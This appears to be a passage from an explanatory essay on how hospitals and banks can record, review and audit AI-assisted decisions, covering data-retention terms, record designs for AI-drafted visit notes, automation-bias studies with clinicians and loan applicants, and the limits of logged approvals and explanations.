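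Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider doesn't keep the prompt or the answer after processing the request. The customer can still save its own copies, so the agreement mainly changes who holds the record. But if the customer receives only a summary of the model's chain of thought, nobody keeps a readable copy of the original.

Such agreements may not be available for every model. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to require 30-day data retention for its most capable models. Anthropic argued that this was essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests, although it expected customers to dislike the decision. That month, OpenAI previewed a safety system designed to work without retention for eligible business customers. A hospital that moves to a more capable model should therefore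 check whether its old terms still apply.

### Two designs for the visit note

Suppose the hospital is choosing between two ways to record AI-drafted notes, both of which include approvals and version changes. A *locked record* also contains the audio, transcript, full prompt, draft and doctor's edits, along with any reasoning the hospital receives. The hospital encrypts the text, requires two people to approve each opening, logs each opening, and deletes the text after two years unless a complaint is open. A *hash record* adds only metadata, such as times and versions, and keyed hashes of the transcript, prompt, draft and signed note.

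Six months after the visit, the patient returns with worse symptoms, and an investigator asks the four questions from the start:

| Question | Locked record | Hash record |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Shows where the instruction was lost | Shows the times, the versions and whether the doctor changed the draft |
| Who was responsible? | Identifies who signed and who approved the template, and shows what each had in front of them | Identifies the same people, but not what they saw |
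| Can the decision be repeated? | Yes, while the model is available, though the text may differ | No, unless the prompt survives elsewhere |
| Why did the model omit the test? | Not directly, but the investigator can experiment with the original prompt | No, and the investigator has no prompt to experiment with |

If the doctor had changed nothing and the software had formatted both texts identically, the hashes of the draft and the signed note would match, and the investigator would know that the test was already missing from the draft. In this case the doctor changed a few words, so the hashes differ and can't show whether one of the changes removed the test.

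The locked record would do more damage than the hash record if it leaked. A health system with 2.5 million recorded visits a year would store up to five million conversations. The hash record contains no text, but it could still reveal a great deal about someone, for example by showing that they visited a cancer clinic every week.

For notes that determine a patient's later care, the locked record seems worth the risk if the hospital can protect it well. The hash record can't show where the instruction disappeared, which is the main question in this case. The hospital can also combine the designs by deleting the text after two years and keeping the metadata and hashes for longer.

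It could reduce the risk further by keeping text for two years only when a missed follow-up would be dangerous, and for 90 days otherwise. The software could use laboratory results to pick those visits. It shouldn't use the signed note, because a note that omits the repeat test would look like one that needs no follow-up. The man's slightly abnormal blood test was already in his chart before the visit, so a rule based on abnormal results would have kept his transcript for two years.

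## Do the people who read logs and explanations catch errors?

People catch most errors they can check against something in front of them, such as a wrong entry in a credit file. They are much worse at catching errors in the model's judgement, and an explanation can make them more likely to accept these errors. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the general tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it.

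### Clinicians and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations stop a biased model from misleading clinicians. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the respiratory failure. Each clinician was assigned two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heat map as an explanation of each prediction.

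Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how the predictions changed that.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased model. The 95% confidence interval for the recovery was −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps may have had no effect or may have reversed more than half of the loss.

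The maps gave the clinicians a fair chance to notice the problem. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a clinician had to work out that a coloured patch over bone meant the model was using age, rather than that the map was imprecise.

Experienced readers catch more errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had first shown everyone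 ten correct suggestions to build trust, and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the figures can't be applied directly to a real clinic.

Training physicians to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 physicians had each completed a 20-hour AI course and were free to ignore ChatGPT. About 70% consulted it, and those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

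### When a citation makes wrong advice convincing

Language models give doctors reasons and references that look much more informative than a heat map. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. For the questions on which the physician and the model had disagreed, the researchers then separated the model's answers by whether they included a supporting citation.

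| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the model's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: gave up the right answer | 8% | 65% |

Physicians followed advice far more often when it came with citations, whether the advice was right or wrong. They also became worse at telling the two apart, as the gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice shrank from 26 points to 12.

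When the model and the physician disagree, citations raise the share of correct final answers by 43 points if the model is right and lower it by 57 if the physician is right. On these figures, citations improve the final answers overall only if the model is right in more than 57% of disagreements. A strong model may well be right that often, and a hospital could measure this before switching citations on. However, the answers with citations were not the same as those without, so they may have been more convincing for other reasons too.

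*AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which written explanations made physicians agree with a diagnosis more often, even though the explanations contained errors. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to check independently.

Timing may also matter. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong. Those who did follow wrong suggestions tended to have seen them early and with little help interpreting them. A hospital could ask doctors to write down their plan ("repeat blood test, six weeks") before opening the draft note, so that they have something to compare it with.

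In all of these experiments, readers could see the wrong answer and question it, but the error in the visit note is an omission. To catch it, a doctor reading a fluent draft has to remember that the missing sentence should be there, so the results probably understate how easy such an error is to miss.

### Applicants looking for a mistake

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has tested explanations on the public. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, showed 8,860 British adults five credit decisions by a simple algorithm. They asked the participants to imagine being the applicant, warned them that the algorithm could make mistakes, and paid them for each decision they correctly accepted or challenged. Two decisions were right, and three were wrongful refusals:

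- The algorithm's data included a debt collection account that the applicant had never had.
- The algorithm refused someone solely because of debt collection accounts, although the applicant earned £180,000 and was using only 11% of their available credit.
- The algorithm ignored an income of £280,000.

Each participant saw one of four explanations. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, where each item came from, and the average for past applicants. The second listed only the facts the algorithm had used, with their importance and the direction of their effect. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact rule. The table shows how many participants challenged each wrongful refusal, and how many felt confident they could challenge a wrong decision.

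| Explanation | Wrong data | One fact outweighed the rest | Income ignored | Felt confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of data | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Facts used | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| Combination | 95% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| Combination and rule | 93% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

Participants who knew more about how the algorithm worked were worse at noticing that it performed badly. Belton and colleagues suggest that participants who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it and stopped asking whether the rule was sensible. They did not design the experiment to test this explanation, but it fits the large drop in the second column when participants saw the rule.

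The results for the wrong data are the most reliable, because participants could verify only that error. In the other two cases, a refusal counted as wrong if it disagreed with the researchers' own prediction of missed payments. A cautious lender might reasonably refuse anyone with recent debt collections, whatever they earn, and some participants may have thought so too. Every group also received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of the four explanations was better than none.

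The woman who was refused a loan would find it harder to spot the error in her data than these participants did. Suppose again that her debts of $2,600 a month include $100 for a loan she has already paid off. Participants could see both the applicant's true circumstances and the data the algorithm had used, but her letter gives only the phrase "excessive obligations in relation to income", with no figure she could recognise as wrong. The experiment is a good argument for printing the figures in the letter and a weaker one for printing the formula, although she would still need the cut-off to plan her next application.

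The confidence column suggests that companies should not rely on asking people whether they like an explanation to test it. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes a firm, praised by the FCA in October 2026, that tested AI-refined complaint replies on consumers, who found the new wording clearer. That result is useful, but a customer who receives a clear letter may still be unable to tell that the decision is wrong. Professionals' confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't, but their confidence did not follow the AI's accuracy.

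### What a logged approval proves

When the loan officer confirms the refusal, the log records a name, a click and a time. The entry is the same whether the officer studied the file and agreed, skimmed it, or believed that overruling the model was not allowed. *From model failure to system harm* cites work arguing that a clinician's presence is not enough for real oversight unless the clinician has the knowledge, time and authority to intervene. An approval field does not record whether the reviewer had them.

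The time between opening and signing is better evidence of review than the signature, but mainly when it is short. The doctor's 52 seconds on the visit note allowed a quick read but not a careful check. If the doctor had signed after four seconds, an investigator could be nearly certain that nobody had read the draft. Ten minutes would prove much less, since the doctor might have been on the phone.

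Timestamps are more useful in bulk. If an officer confirms 60 refusals in 20 minutes, the average is 20 seconds each, which no single entry would show.

Hospitals can also count how many drafts doctors sign unchanged, but a high figure doesn't show whether the doctors caught the errors. In the study at the University of California, Davis, 18% of drafts left out something the physician would have included. If two doctors each received 100 drafts with 18 such omissions, one might edit only those 18 and fix them all. The other might make style changes to 18 drafts at random, only about three of which would have an omission. Both would have left 82% of drafts unchanged, and a hospital couldn't tell them apart from a log that recorded edits without their content.

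The bank can measure directly how often its officers catch errors by planting some. Airport security services test X-ray screeners this way, inserting images of fictional weapons among those of real bags. A bank could add ten invented applications, each with an obvious mistake in the debt figure, and count how many the officer questions. An officer who normally catches half of these mistakes has less than a one in a thousand chance of missing all ten. A hospital would need to use simulated visits, because a planted error in a real note could harm a patient.

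### What auditors and supervisors can see

There is less evidence about auditors than about doctors or applicants. There seem to be no published figures on how often auditors open AI logs in banks or hospitals, or how many errors they find. The Massachusetts case against the student lender Earnest shows that outside investigators can use policies and internal messages to question years of decisions, but one case can't show how often such investigations succeed.

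Surveys mostly ask firms which controls they have, and the answers suggest that many auditors start at a disadvantage because firms only partly understand their AI. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, found that 46% of firms using or planning to use AI had only a "partial understanding" of it, while 34% claimed complete understanding. Having a way to explain AI evidently doesn't guarantee understanding it, since 81% of the firms already using AI had some method of doing so, and 64% used Shapley values.

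The firms attributed much of the gap to models they had bought, and the next survey, published in October 2026, shows the difference more clearly. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, but only 24% did so for systems from outside suppliers. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, and that 81% of firms relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts to govern such systems. An internal auditor may therefore be checking the supplier's paperwork for many of the most important systems. The two surveys don't establish a trend, because the respondents and the scope of the questions changed.

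Human approval and checks before launch were common in the 2026 survey, while continued monitoring and periodic review were significantly less common. If approval is often a formality, later review should be the more common practice, because it would expose the problem. The FCA found that some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in what an auditor could examine.

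Auditors may never review some systems, because they can't ask for the logs of a system that is missing from the bank's inventory. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) describes a survey of 300 banking leaders in which 92% reported at least one language model that their bank had developed or was running outside formal governance. SAS and Microsoft, which sell products in this market, took part in the research, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

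### Tested performance or reasons?

Results like these support the view that hospitals and banks should spend less effort on explanations and more on testing. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they had good evidence that it did. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current explanation methods can't reliably justify a decision about one patient, and that thorough validation is a better safeguard.

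Many in finance hold a similar view. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants from banks and insurers said it was no longer feasible to understand how the most complex models turn inputs into outputs. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA is also concerned about firms that explain how a model works without showing that it produces good results for customers.

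The experiments with clinicians matter here because if a heat map or a citation doesn't help a doctor reject bad advice, the hospital has to find that advice before the doctor sees it. Adding a human reader doesn't guarantee better results either. *AI Consilium* cites two randomised trials in which physicians working with a language model did not automatically do better than the model alone.

But performance tests also miss some errors. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited. The model could score well on records from the same hospital but fail at hospitals where priests visit at other times. Researchers found the problem by examining what the model relied on. Explanations may therefore be more useful to developers, who can investigate for weeks, than to doctors who have only a minute.

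Lenders also have trouble catching wrongful refusals, the errors that applicants complain about, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can check its predictions only for the loans it made, so wrongful refusals hardly appear in its results.

The main reply to London and to Ghassemi and colleagues is that an institution owes each person reasons for its decision about them. Suppose the bank proves that its model is right about 97% of applicants. The woman still doesn't know whether she is among the other 3%, and testing the model wouldn't remove the $100 debt from her file. Experiments on doctors' reliance can't settle whether she is entitled to reasons, because that entitlement doesn't depend on reasons making doctors more accurate. The FCA's experiment is more relevant, since more than nine in ten participants challenged a refusal based on wrong data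 once they could see the data.

The rate of omissions in tested drafts would help the hospital decide whether to keep the software. But the man whose blood test was missed is owed an explanation of what happened to the doctor's instruction, and only the records of his own visit can provide that.

Testing and individual reasons compete only when the more accurate model can't provide faithful ones, which is likelier with X-rays than with loans.
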